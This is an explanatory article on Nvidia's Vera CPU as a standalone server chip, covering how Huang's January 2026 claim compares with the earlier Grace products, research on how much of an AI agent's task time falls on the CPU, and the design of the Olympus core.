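# Nvidia's Vera CPU as a standalone data center processor

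## What Nvidia announced and what was new about it

Vera is a server central processing unit (CPU), the kind of chip that runs operating systems and ordinary programs. It has 88 cores that use the Arm instruction set. Its maker, Nvidia, is the American company that leads the market for the graphics processing units (GPUs) behind most AI models. Nvidia places Vera next to its GPUs in AI systems. It also sells Vera for servers without GPUs, where it competes with Intel's Xeon and AMD's Epyc, the two families that have long dominated the server market.

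Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced standalone sales of Vera in a Bloomberg interview on January 26, 2026, using the phrase "for the very first time". Nvidia had sold a CPU on its own before, though several news reports took him to mean that it hadn't. It announced an earlier CPU, Grace, for servers without GPUs in 2022, but found no large buyer for that version until 2026. The change was mostly in scale, as big customers began to order Nvidia CPUs on their own and Nvidia began to treat those orders as a business.

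### What a CPU does in a data center

Every server in a data center has at least one CPU. The CPU starts the machine, runs its operating system and executes programs such as databases, websites, compilers and scripts that move files. A GPU does many similar calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic inside an AI model, but it depends on a CPU to load its data and launch its work.

A server CPU contains many cores, each able to run its own program. A thread is one stream of instructions running on a core. Each of Vera's 88 cores can run two threads at once, so the chip can run 176. More cores let a chip do more jobs at once, but how quickly it finishes a job that can't be split up depends on the speed of a single core. Designers have to trade core count against core speed because all the cores share the chip's limited silicon and power.

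The CPU sits in a socket on the server's main board. Most servers have one or two sockets, which the industry calls 1P and 2P. Each chip has a thermal design power (TDP), the heat in watts that the cooling must be able to remove. Data center operators use TDP to plan how many servers a room can hold. TDPs are not always directly comparable. NVIDIA's 500-watt rating for its Grace Superchip, a module with two CPUs and 144 cores, includes memory, while ratings for Xeon and Epyc exclude it because their memory sits in separate slots.

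An instruction set is the list of elementary commands that a core can carry out. Xeon and Epyc use one called x86. Vera uses the instruction set of Arm, a British company that licenses both the instruction set and finished core designs to chipmakers. A program compiled for x86 will not run on an Arm chip unless someone recompiles it or runs it through a translation layer, which is slower. This makes switching harder for a company with decades of x86 software.

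In a GPU server, the host CPU prepares data, schedules work and keeps the GPUs busy. Nvidia created Grace for this job. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Unveils Grace* described the chip as filling a "CPU-sized hole" in the company's AI servers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said that a slow host CPU holds back millions of dollars' worth of other chips, so Nvidia had always bought the most expensive CPUs it could find and eventually built its own.

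A standalone CPU here means one sold for servers that do not have to contain an Nvidia GPU, though the buyer still normally gets it inside a server or a rack. A customer who orders one of Nvidia's GPU racks takes the host CPU that comes with it, but one who wants a server for databases or code compilation can choose among Xeon, Epyc and several Arm chips, so Nvidia has to win that order on the merits of the CPU.

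### The January interview

Nvidia had just bought another $2 billion of shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out computing power for AI. While explaining the deal to Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow, Huang said Nvidia would offer Vera "as a standalone part of the infrastructure". He said customers could already run their software on Nvidia's GPUs and could now use Nvidia's CPUs for any CPU work. Jacobs (2026), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's Vera CPU will challenge Xeon and Epyc*, reproduces the beginning of Ludlow's post, dated January 26, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new Vera CPU will be a competitor to AMD EPYC* has a longer version of the remarks.

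The new part of Huang's announcement was that Nvidia would sell Vera as a standalone processor. The chip was already on the company's roadmap as the partner of Rubin, its next GPU. "We haven't announced any of our CPU design wins," Huang said, using the industry's term for a customer's commitment to build around a chip, but he promised that there would be many. Bass and King reported in *Nvidia invests US$2b more in CoreWeave, offers new chip*, Bloomberg's news story on the interview, that he declined to name any customer besides CoreWeave.

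CoreWeave's position was less firm than some of the coverage suggested. Huang said the company would "have to race" if it wanted to be the first to put Vera into service, which supports little more than a claim to early access. Bass and King accordingly placed it "among the first" to deploy the chip. Zuhair wrote in *NVIDIA’s “Dearest” Neocloud, CoreWeave, to Get Early Access to Next-Gen Vera CPUs* that it would be the first, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pumps another $2 billion into CoreWeave* called it "apparently the first".

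Bass and King immediately concluded that Nvidia would be challenging Intel and AMD inside data centers, and that Vera might also replace chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Amazon's Graviton. Intel's shares fell by as much as 4.4% that day and AMD's by as much as 2.7%.

### Grace had been there before

Bass and King also wrote that Nvidia had never before offered such a chip on a stand-alone basis, and that its earlier CPUs came only in systems that combined them with other chips. Jacobs made much the same claim. Huang's statement, taken literally, was only that Nvidia would be offering *Vera* for the very first time, which is true of any new product. Nvidia's announcements over the previous four years contradict the broader claim.

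On March 22, 2022, NVIDIA (2022) introduced the Grace CPU Superchip and called it the company's first "discrete data center CPU" based on Arm's Neoverse cores. The module joins two Grace chips with a fast link and has no GPU. Nvidia presented it as a complement to Grace Hopper, which pairs one Grace with one GPU and had been announced the year before. According to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Introduces 144-Core Grace CPU ‘Superchip’ for AI, HPC* (2022), server makers could build the Superchip into "standalone CPU-only systems" or into servers with one, two, four or eight GPUs. So Nvidia was using the word "standalone" for a CPU product almost four years before the Bloomberg interview.

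Two months later NVIDIA (2022) announced that ASUS, Foxconn, GIGABYTE, QCT, Supermicro and Wiwynn would release dozens of Grace server models starting in the first half of 2023, some with the CPU Superchip and some with Grace Hopper. In May 2025 *NVIDIA Grace CPU C1 Gains Broad Support in Edge, Telco and Storage*, by Nvidia's Ivan Goldwasser, described a smaller version, the C1, which is a single Grace for one-socket servers, and listed six manufacturers developing systems with it. WEKA and Supermicro were using Grace in storage products, and supercomputing centers in Texas and Taiwan were using it for simulation and AI.

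Bloomberg's sentence doesn't fit the C1, which has one CPU and doesn't require a GPU, although one of its telecom uses adds a small one. The sentence is technically defensible for the Superchip, because the Superchip combines one Grace with another.

Nvidia sold Grace as a CPU-only product, but only as a sideline. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says every edge device will become autonomous* reports that Nvidia sold nearly 2.5 million Grace units before Vera. The great majority probably went into GPU systems, since a single Grace Blackwell rack, Nvidia's main AI product of 2025, takes 36 of them. xpu.pub's *Adopting Grace, Meta is Nvidia’s First Major Server-Processor Customer* describes Grace as a chip that Nvidia had paired with its GPUs until the Meta deal. Meta signed its contract in early 2026, after Huang's interview.

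That contract makes the January phrase even harder to reconcile with the history, because the first big standalone order included the older chip. Meta agreed to run Grace by itself in its production data centers, with Vera to follow. *Meta will deploy standalone Nvidia Grace CPUs in production*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes the two companies calling this the first "large-scale Grace-only deployment". The qualifier "large-scale" is accurate, because there had already been smaller installations.

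### What did change with Vera

The clearest technical difference between Vera and Grace is who designed the cores. For Grace, Nvidia licensed a finished core from Arm, the Neoverse V2, which any other licensee could also use. For Vera, it designed its own core, called Olympus. Nvidia calls Vera its "first fully custom data center CPU", and "first" is accurate here. Nvidia had designed Arm cores before, called Denver and Carmel, but it used them in its Tegra chips and never in a data center CPU.

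Nvidia also changed what it offers around the chip. It had supplied Grace to server makers as a module or a single processor. With Vera it designed a complete rack of 256 liquid-cooled CPUs, while its partners build more conventional servers with one or two sockets. And it described a particular job for these machines. Goldwasser had recommended the C1 for telecom sites, storage and other places where power is short. The launch announcement from NVIDIA (2026) puts Vera at the center of large AI installations, running the code and the tools that AI agents call on. (An agent is an AI model that works in steps and uses other software along the way.)

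Nvidia still uses Vera as a host for GPUs, besides offering it as a standalone processor. Each Vera in its largest Rubin system hosts two GPUs, and Nvidia has also published designs for smaller eight-GPU servers that use Vera as the host. Amazon, which announced plans in August to bring Vera to its cloud, describes it as both a host CPU and a standalone one.

In *Nvidia is challenging 20 years of datacenter CPU design*, the analyst Ryan Shrout writes that Nvidia no longer treats the CPU as an "attach story", meaning a part that customers take along with their GPUs. He thinks the company now sees the CPU market as worth fighting over in its own right. Shrout used to run technical marketing at Intel, so he knows how chip companies present such things. His reading fits the order of events better than the idea of a first-ever sale does, because Nvidia had a standalone CPU for years before it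 gained a business selling one in the first months of 2026.

### Huang in March

On March 16, seven weeks after the interview, Huang launched Vera at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference in San Jose, and gave a slightly different account of its origins. "We never thought we would be selling CPUs standalone," he said, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). He added that Nvidia was now selling a lot of them and that they would "for sure" become a multi-billion dollar business.

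The remark cannot be quite right as a statement about Nvidia's plans, because the company had promoted CPU-only servers since 2022. It more likely means that nobody at Nvidia expected such sales to amount to much, which fits the history of Grace. Understood this way, the remark is more informative than the January phrase, because it suggests that demand surprised the company and that Nvidia did not set out years ago to compete with Xeon and Epyc. In January Huang could point only to CoreWeave. The March announcement listed Alibaba, ByteDance, Meta and Oracle among the companies working with Nvidia to deploy the chip, but gave no quantities or prices.

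Huang was more specific about competition with Intel and AMD in March than he had been in January, and in one respect more modest. In the Stratechery interview, recorded just after the keynote, he argued that the CPUs of the past decade suit cloud companies, which rent them out by the core and so want as many cores per chip as possible, with the speed of each core secondary. Shrout's figures support this: a top Xeon had 14 to 18 cores in 2014 and a current Epyc has 128, while the performance of a single core only about doubled. For agents, Huang wants the fastest single thread he can get, because expensive GPUs sit waiting while a CPU finishes each step.

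This is an argument that Vera does a different job from most Xeons and Epycs, a narrower claim than January's suggestion that customers could use Nvidia CPUs wherever they had CPU work. Asked how Nvidia's partnership with Intel fitted in, Huang said that part of the world was happy with Arm, but conceded that many enterprises had software they did not want to move and that x86 was "really important" for them.

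Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's business with the largest data center operators, told reporters at GTC that Nvidia would build only one model of Vera. "The world is not going to be served by one SKU of CPU," he said, "and that is not our intention." A SKU is a separately sold version of a product. Intel and AMD sell server chips ranging from small and cheap to very large, and a company trying to replace them across the market would need a similar range. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia will only produce one 88-core Vera CPU model* (2026), which reported on the briefing, concluded that Nvidia had no plans to compete against AMD and Intel, "for now, at least".

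Another Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs* (2026), called Vera Nvidia's entry into direct CPU sales and a competitor to Intel and AMD in the traditional CPU market. The two verdicts are compatible because Vera competes with Xeon and Epyc for sockets in AI data centers, where one fast CPU model may be enough. Buck disclaimed the rest of the market, which Nvidia could not cover with a single 88-core chip anyway. His statement should carry more weight on Vera's scope than Huang's January remark because it describes a product decision.

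### From announcement to delivery

The main dates of 2026 run as follows.

- January 26: Huang announces standalone sales of Vera in the Bloomberg interview.
- March 16: Nvidia launches Vera at GTC. It describes the chip as in full production and promises systems from its partners in the second half of the year.
- May 18: NVIDIA (2026) reports the first deliveries. Buck took servers by hand to the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and to Oracle's cloud division. CoreWeave, which had been going to race for first place, was not among the four.
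- May 31: Nvidia launches Vera servers at GTC Taipei. NVIDIA scheduled Huang's keynote there for 11 a.m. on June 1, Taipei time, which was still the evening of May 31 in the United States.
- July 21: Nvidia releases a detailed description of the chip's architecture to the technical press. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera CPU Is Architected For The Agentic AI Era*, published his account that day.
- Late August: Nvidia presents further details at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. Wang (2026), in *Hot Chips 2026*, describes the company as pushing deeper into the standalone server market.
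- August 27: Nvidia announces that Amazon's cloud division has received its first Vera server.
- Autumn: the period in which Nvidia's schedule puts the first volume shipments and the first Vera servers for rent in the cloud.
- November 16: Nvidia announces a version of the Vera rack for scientific computing.

Nvidia delivered only a handful of machines in May, and SpaceXAI, for one, was still evaluating the chip. The autumn entry is based on plans. Oracle planned to start deploying Vera in 2026 and to reach hundreds of thousands of CPUs, and the Texas Advanced Computing Center expected to have Vera machines in its Horizon supercomputer before the end of the year. *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (Lilly, 2026) reported that Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin platform in early August. Those are GPU systems in which Vera is the host, so they do not show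 when standalone servers started to ship in quantity.

There was a good deal of news about Vera in August, but Huang made no new announcement about selling it separately. In his statement in the quarterly results that NVIDIA (2026) published on August 26, he discussed demand for AI computing and the Vera Rubin platform but did not mention standalone CPUs. The results also list the unveiling of Vera as "the first CPU built for AI agents" among the highlights, though Nvidia had already launched the chip in March.

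The new statement that month came from the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, who told investors that Nvidia expected its CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. She said this would make Nvidia "one of the world's leading server CPU suppliers". Her forecast, as Lilly quotes it, does not separate CPUs sold alone from those sold with GPUs. Even so, it is a big change for a company that never thought it would be in this business. Nvidia could become a leading supplier without contradicting Buck if AI data centers buy enough of the one CPU model it makes.

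## What AI agents ask of a CPU

Huang's case for Vera depends on how an agent's task alternates between a model on a GPU and ordinary programs on a CPU. Neither side can start its next step until the other has finished, so if the CPU's steps take up much of the total time, a faster core shortens the whole task. Measurements of the CPU's share range from about a tenth to about nine tenths, depending on the agent, but they include some time spent waiting for a disk, a network or a person.

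### One task, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test is failing. The agent then works in a loop.

1. A GPU runs the model on the request and on everything else in the conversation so far. The model writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the reply ends in a tool call, a request to run something outside the model. In an example from NVIDIA, the model first states that it should compile and run a small C program and then writes the exact command.
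2. The agent's control program, which runs on a CPU, passes the command to a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little harm. If the task has no sandbox yet, the CPU has to start one and load the project's files into it.
3. The CPU runs the command. Depending on the tool, that means compiling code, running tests, searching files, querying a database or fetching a web page.
4. The control program adds the output to the conversation. In Nvidia's example this is the text "Hello, world!" and a code that signals success.
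5. The GPU processes the new text, and the model writes either another tool call or its final answer.

The GPU keeps its intermediate results for the earlier conversation in the KV cache. As long as they remain there, it only has to process the new text in each round.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) measures this loop using eight months of logs from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, in their daily work. The logs are the research team's own, and the team is based at the University of Washington and two Chinese universities. An average request took 4.3 minutes and involved 8.8 calls to the model and 10.8 tool calls. The model's turns were short, with a median output of 214 tokens.

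Nvidia told reporters that a single session may make hundreds of trips between GPU and CPU, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Performance Claims And Olympus Core Architecture Revealed*. Some sessions do, but they are not typical. The median session in the logs had 25 tool calls, the mean was 101, and 90% of sessions had 176 or fewer.

Most steps contained a single tool call, so the work was largely sequential. Nvidia found the same pattern in records of 163,594 agent sessions, where each step in a long chain needed the result of the one before, with occasional bursts of parallel work. In one 33-minute Claude Code session, the main agent spent most of the run on such a chain. Nvidia takes this as evidence that agents benefit from fast CPU cores, but a sequential chain can still spend most of its time on the GPU, and Nvidia does not say how the time was divided between the two.

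### The same loop in training

Nvidia also wants Vera to run the sandboxes for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful behavior more likely. *Sandman* (2026), a paper about a service that supplies such sandboxes, describes how this works for coding tasks. Each task consists of a reported software problem, the project's code at a fixed version, a prepared sandbox image and a set of tests. The agent works through the loop above in a sandbox, and each attempt is called a rollout. When the agent stops, the training system applies its changes in a second, clean sandbox and runs the tests there to produce a reward.

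The model makes several attempts at each task from the same starting point. As *ROSE* (2026) describes, the system then uses the attempts and their rewards to update the model's weights, copies the new weights to the GPUs that generate rollouts, and starts again. Sixteen attempts at each of 128 tasks would need 2,048 sandboxes, not counting those for grading. Nobody is waiting for any single answer, so the goal is to finish as many attempts per hour as possible.

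Rollouts take up most of the training time. *VenusRL* (2026) puts their share at over 70%, and *PEARL* (2026) measured 81.8% for a small model on coding tasks, even with four times as many GPUs assigned to rollouts as to weight updates. CPU time is only part of these figures, because a rollout includes the model's text generation, which runs on GPUs, as well as the work in the sandbox.

### Core speed and core count

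Amdahl's law gives the most that a faster core can do for one task. If the CPU accounts for a fraction f of the time, and a new core does that part s times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

A task of 100 rounds, each with 3 seconds on the GPU and 2 seconds on the CPU, takes 500 seconds, and the CPU's share of that time, f, is 0.4. NVIDIA claims that Vera is up to 1.5 times as fast as competing x86 chips in sandbox work. A core 1.5 times as fast would speed up the whole task by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/1.5), or about 1.15, cutting the time by 13% to 433 seconds. Even with an infinitely fast CPU, the task would take 300 seconds because the GPU work would remain.

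The law also explains why CPUs have become more of a concern as GPUs have improved. If a new GPU halves its time per round to 1.5 seconds, the task time falls to 350 seconds and the CPU's share rises to 57%. The same faster core then speeds up the task by a factor of 1.24.

Doubling the number of cores lets about twice as many tasks run together, but if each step uses one core at a time, a single task still takes 500 seconds. AMD bases its case for chips with more cores on this effect. Faster cores also let a chip handle more tasks, because each core finishes a task's CPU work sooner and is free for the next. The best argument for Vera's design is that extra cores can't shorten the chain of steps, as NVIDIA points out. Whether that justifies having fewer cores depends on how much a buyer values getting each answer quickly over getting many answers.

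A test at Brown University supports most of this. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) replayed 39 recorded terminal tasks on an Intel desktop chip. Giving one agent four cores instead of one made the CPU side of a task at most 5% faster. With eight agents on eight cores, the median CPU-side time rose from 11.1 to 13.4 seconds because the agents competed for shared parts of the chip. By that measure, the eight cores did as much work as between six and seven cores would have done without the competition.

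However, some tools can use many cores at once, and requests queue when a server is busy. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), by Wonmi Choi and colleagues, used a rented AMD Epyc server to test a question-answering agent that searches documents. Adiletta and colleagues report that going from two cores to eight cut the agent's response time by a factor of 13 in one configuration. That gain is much larger than the fourfold increase in cores, which suggests that two cores had been overloaded.

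Memory can also run out before the cores do. *AgentCgroup* (2026), which measured 144 coding tasks, found that memory was the main limit on how many agents fit on one machine. Peak memory use reached 15.4 times the average. Operators who reserve enough memory for the peaks leave most of it unused. On the production servers in *VenusRL*, sandboxes used about 8% of a machine's memory on average.

### How much of the time agents spend on CPUs

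*A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to the subject when it appeared in November 2025. It has since been revised and renamed *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*. Three of its five authors are at the Georgia Institute of Technology and two are at Intel, which benefits from research showing that server CPUs matter. The researchers ran five kinds of agent on two systems, one pairing a 64-core Intel Xeon with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 GPU and the other pairing Grace with the faster H200.

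| Agent's work | What the tool does | Tool's share of time, Xeon and RTX Pro 6000 | Tool's share of time, Grace and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | Searches a 115 GB collection | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry, large molecules | Computes molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from the web | Summarizes pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Coding | Runs Bash and Python | 25–38% | up to 65% |
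| Mathematics | Calls a remote calculator | about 12% | about 23% |

Under Amdahl's law, a core 1.5 times as fast can speed up a task by a factor of 1.42 if 89% of the task is CPU work, and by 1.15 if 38% is. The highest CPU shares come from somewhat special cases, though. The document agent used exact search, which compares a question with every entry and takes much more work than approximate methods. All the models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and a larger model would take longer over each reply, reducing the CPU's share.

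Raj and colleagues attribute the rise in the coding agent's figure, from at most 38% to as much as 65%, to the faster GPU. That is probably the main cause, but the two systems also have different CPUs. Doubling the number of simultaneous coding tasks from 64 to 128 made the average Bash step take 1.94 times as long on Grace and 1.53 times as long on the Xeon.

They also measured energy on the Grace system, counting only what the chips used above idle. The CPU used 61% of this energy in document search, 42–57% in web summaries, and 11–18% in mathematics. In coding, it used 10–16% with up to eight tasks at once and 33% with 128. A CPU may therefore account for a large part of a coding task's duration and still use much less energy than the GPU. The method attributes all of the module's non-GPU power to the CPU, so it may overstate the CPU's share.

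*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of agent, comparing ten applications. Most of the team is at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with one member each from Alibaba and ByteDance, which both plan to use Vera. In five of the ten applications, tools and other parts outside the language model took more time than the model or a similar amount. For an agent that operates a desktop computer, the sandbox took over 70% of the time. For one that does machine-learning research, experiments took 90%, but they ran in sandboxes with their own GPUs, so a faster CPU would have done little to speed them up.

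For coding agents, *AgentCgroup* attributes 55–60% of task time to tool calls and to starting the sandbox and the agent. In the coding-agent logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, tools took 59.8% of the response time.

### What a faster core can reach

Zhu and colleagues' figure is weaker support for faster CPUs than it appears, because most of the time went to long calls that may not have kept a CPU busy. The median tool call took 0.3 seconds, while calls of more than a minute made up 4% of the total and 85% of the time. Some of these long calls were questions to the user, and some were jobs for a second agent, which means more work for a GPU. For Codex, 304 of the 342 hours of tool time came from one tool that is usually used to wait for an earlier command to finish. That command might be a compiler keeping the CPU busy or a script waiting for a download.

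Adiletta and colleagues tested the effect of core speed more directly. They replaced the model's live answers with recorded ones and artificial delays, ran the tasks at different clock speeds, and subtracted the delays from the results. Raising the clock from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz, an increase of 120%, made the rest of the task only about 1.15 times as fast with one agent and 1.34 times as fast with eight. Amdahl's law implies that about a quarter of the CPU-side time depended on the clock with one agent and a little under half with eight. Doubling the memory's data rate changed the single agent's median time by about 1%.

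The 433-second result in the 500-second example depends on a faster core shortening all 200 seconds of CPU time. If it speeds up only a quarter of that time, the task takes 483 seconds. If it speeds up just under half, the task takes about 469.

This is a warning against the simple calculation more than a forecast for Vera, because a newly designed core can also do more in each clock cycle, unlike a desktop chip that only runs at a higher clock. Other evidence points the other way. *AgentLens* (2026) divided the processor time of tool calls by their duration and found that they kept an average of 1.01 to 1.34 cores busy across four agent frameworks. A core counts as busy while it waits for memory, but normally not while a program waits for a disk or a network. Perplexity, the AI search company, found in its own trial that Vera finished a coding job about 1.5 times as fast as an x86 chip.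 The share of CPU time that a better core can shorten evidently varies a lot with the tools an agent uses, so a buyer would have to measure it on their own workload.

### Do slow CPUs leave GPUs idle?

If Huang is right that expensive GPUs are idle while a CPU finishes each step, a better CPU could pay for itself. In the 500-second example, a GPU serving only this agent would be idle for 200 seconds.

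In a commercial service, though, the GPU works on requests from other agents while one agent's code compiles. NVIDIA acknowledges in a technical post that the GPU in a fully subscribed data center "does not wait through those gaps". That statement is hard to reconcile with the company's more general warnings about GPUs waiting for CPUs, and it describes shared services more accurately than those warnings do.

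GPUs in such services do have spare capacity, but for other reasons. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs. The researchers are from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. GPU utilization was 74.8% during the day and 61.4% on weekday nights, when requests fell to less than a fifth of their daytime level. Utilization plainly dropped at night because customers were asleep.

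GPUs are much less busy by a stricter measure, the share of time their arithmetic units are working. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (Nourai and Bastani, 2026) reports that these units were busy only about 6–11% of the time when serving two large models. It attributes this to the need for quick replies, which limits how many requests a GPU can handle together, and to waits for the GPU's own memory. Neither cause involves the CPU. Nourai and Bastani's company, OpenInfer, is developing software to use the idle capacity, so they have a reason to emphasize its size.

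A shortage of CPU capacity can still leave GPUs without enough work. This happened when Raj and colleagues sent a web agent so many requests that demand for CPU time reached about three times the supply. Limiting the number of requests in progress to 64 raised throughput by a factor of 1.7 on the same hardware. More cores, faster cores or additional CPU servers would also have relieved the shortage. The result is a good reason to buy more CPU capacity alongside GPUs, perhaps in separate servers, but it does not favor faster cores over more cores.

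#### The KV cache

Nvidia concedes that busy GPUs don't sit idle during tool calls, but argues that slow calls can still create extra work because of the KV cache. The longer a call takes, the more likely the GPU is to delete that agent's cache to make room for another user. If that happens, the GPU has to process the whole conversation again when the result arrives.

In Zhu and colleagues' logs, this effect occurred mostly when people paused to think. After a tool result, the cache still held 97.5% of the conversation on average, compared with 84.4% after a user message. Misses began to appear after gaps of about five minutes. A faster core would therefore help the cache if it cut a build from six minutes to four, but not if it cut one from 30 seconds to 20.

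The remaining misses still matter because the conversations are so long. Judging by their token counts, the two services reprocessed about 744 million old tokens after tool results, or about 40% of all the old tokens they reprocessed. Part of that came from resending the model's own previous output, which is unrelated to slow tools. A company with less spare memory might delete caches sooner than Anthropic and OpenAI do, and Nvidia's argument would then apply more strongly to it.

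#### Training

Idle GPUs are a more serious problem in synchronous reinforcement learning. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that every rollout in a batch must finish before the system can update the model, so the slowest rollout leaves many GPUs idle. If a slow sandbox causes the delay, a faster CPU core shortens the wait for the whole cluster.

Nvidia illustrates the benefit with a hypothetical CPU that completes 45% of its evaluations in a given period, while Vera, with cores 1.8 times as fast, completes up to 85%. The example overstates the benefit, because cores 1.8 times as fast would raise 45% to only 81%, even if rollouts consisted entirely of CPU work. If the CPU took 40% of the time, as in the 500-second task, each rollout would be only 1.22 times as fast.

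Better scheduling recovers much of the lost time without new CPUs. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes the basic method of running many rollouts at once, so that the GPU can generate text for some while tools run for others. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, measured the effect in synchronous training, where total time fell from 10.22 to 8.32 hours on coding tasks and from 13.37 to 8.44 hours on ALFWorld, a simulated household.

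Asynchronous training goes further by updating the model from finished rollouts while others continue. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), synchronous training completed three updates in 7.5 hours, while asynchronous training completed seven. Even with asynchronous training, the GPUs that perform the updates waited for rollouts 41% of the time with one coding agent and 66% with another. Faster sandboxes or more GPUs for generating rollouts would reduce those waits. *Sandman* adds that a rollout waiting for its sandbox still occupies one of a limited number of slots, so delays can lower output even when the GPUs appear busy.

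*RollArt* (2025) found that interaction with the environments lengthened batches of rollouts by up to 21.3% over the ideal, so eliminating that excess would shorten them by at most 18%. The worst delays came from failures. When environments timed out, the average time rose to 513 seconds, and resetting them took up 78% of the rollout. A faster CPU would reduce these delays only if overloaded processors had caused the timeouts.

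## The Olympus core

Nvidia designed Olympus to gain speed mainly by doing more work in each clock cycle rather than by running at a higher clock speed. The most detailed accounts of the core come from Nvidia: its *Olympus CPU Core Software Optimization Guide* (2025), a manual for programmers, and a July 2026 white paper that GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture* reproduces.

Olympus is a more conventional design than Denver, the Nvidia core that preceded Carmel in the Tegra chips. Denver executed instructions in order and relied on software to rearrange them beforehand. Olympus rearranges them in hardware, as Intel's and AMD's server cores do.

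### Instructions per cycle

Instructions per cycle (IPC) is the average number of instructions that a core completes in one tick of its clock. Together with the clock frequency, it determines how long a program takes:

time = number of instructions / (IPC × clock frequency)

A program of 12 billion instructions takes one second on a core that averages 3 instructions per cycle (IPC) at 4 GHz. Raising the IPC to 4.5 cuts the time to 0.67 seconds. Matching that time by raising the clock speed alone would take 6 GHz, and AMD's fastest Epycs reach only 5.0 GHz, according to ServeTheHome. Higher frequencies also use more power, which makes them hard to sustain when every core is busy. Nvidia gives this as its reason for favoring high IPC.

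Neither the manual nor the white paper gives a clock speed for Vera. Nvidia reports up to 1.8 times the performance per core of AMD's 128-core Epyc 9755, and up to 1.9 times the IPC, on the same four kinds of work. If both maximums came from the same program, and the two chips executed about the same number of instructions, Vera's clock would be about 95% of the Epyc's. This estimate is weak because Arm and x86 versions of a program contain different numbers of instructions. The Epyc can reach 4.1 GHz but may run slower under a full load.

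### An instruction's path through the core

When an agent runs a Python script, the Python interpreter, which is a compiled program, reads one small step of the script at a time and jumps to the machine code for that kind of step. This code checks the types of the objects involved, follows pointers to their values, does perhaps one addition, and jumps again. A compiler processes a source file similarly. Both programs contain a lot of machine code, with many branches and memory lookups for each arithmetic operation.

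A branch is an instruction that may send the program to a different place in its code. The core can't confirm the destination until it executes the branch, several cycles after fetching it, so it predicts the destination and continues from there. If the prediction is wrong, the core throws away the work it did in the meantime.

Nvidia added what it calls a neural branch predictor for branches that are hard to predict. Such predictors usually give a weight to the outcome of each recent branch and base their prediction on the weighted sum. Nvidia has not explained how its version differs. Research on neural predictors goes back to the late 1990s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*.

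Olympus can also follow two taken branches (branches that actually jump) per cycle, which matters a great deal for an interpreter. If the program jumps after every fifth instruction, a core that follows one jump per cycle can collect at most five useful instructions per cycle, however many it can decode, while a core that follows two can collect ten. Nvidia concedes that other chipmakers advertise the same ability but argues that their cores achieve it under narrower conditions. It measured up to 3.5 times as many taken branches per cycle on Olympus as on the Epyc. Part of that ratio reflects Olympus's higher IPC, because a core that finishes the same program in fewer cycles executes more branches per cycle.

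The fetch unit then collects instructions from a 64 KB cache, twice the size of the one in Zen 5, the core in AMD's current Epycs. The cache can supply 128 bytes per cycle, and the fetch unit can pass up to 16 instructions to a queue that holds 48, according to ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU*. Arm instructions are 32 bits long, not 64 as the article states, so 128 bytes hold 32 of them, twice as many as the fetch unit can pass on. The extra capacity is probably useful because a jump skips the rest of a block.

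Next, the decoder turns up to ten instructions per cycle into internal operations. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail* compares this with eight for Zen 5 and six for the cores in Grace and Intel's Granite Rapids Xeons. These figures exaggerate the differences. A reader's comment under the Tom's Hardware article points out that Zen 5 and Grace's core keep recently decoded instructions in a special cache, which lets them pass on eight operations per cycle. Nvidia left that cache out of Olympus, arguing that large programs overflow it, so a core running an interpreter or a compiler is better off with a big instruction cache and a wide decoder.

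After decoding, the core renames registers, the small storage slots that hold instructions' values. Two instructions may use the same register for unrelated values, so renaming gives each value its own physical slot and neither instruction has to wait for the other. Olympus can rename ten operations per cycle. It records operations in a reorder buffer and executes each one when its inputs are ready, regardless of program order. While the core waits for the interpreter's next object to arrive from memory, it can work on later instructions that don't need that object.

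A larger reorder buffer lets a core find more of this independent work. Nvidia describes its buffer as large, but ServeTheHome notes that the company did not disclose the buffer's size or the number of physical registers. These are some of the most important figures for a core of this type, and without them outsiders can't compare this part of Olympus with its rivals.

Olympus also uses memory renaming and value prediction to shorten chains of instructions that depend on one another. Interpreters often store a result in memory in one step and load it back in the next. Memory renaming, which recent AMD cores also use, passes the value straight to the later instruction. With value prediction, if a load keeps returning the same value, the core predicts that value again, lets the dependent instructions proceed, and checks the prediction afterwards. Nvidia doesn't report how much each technique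 contributes separately.

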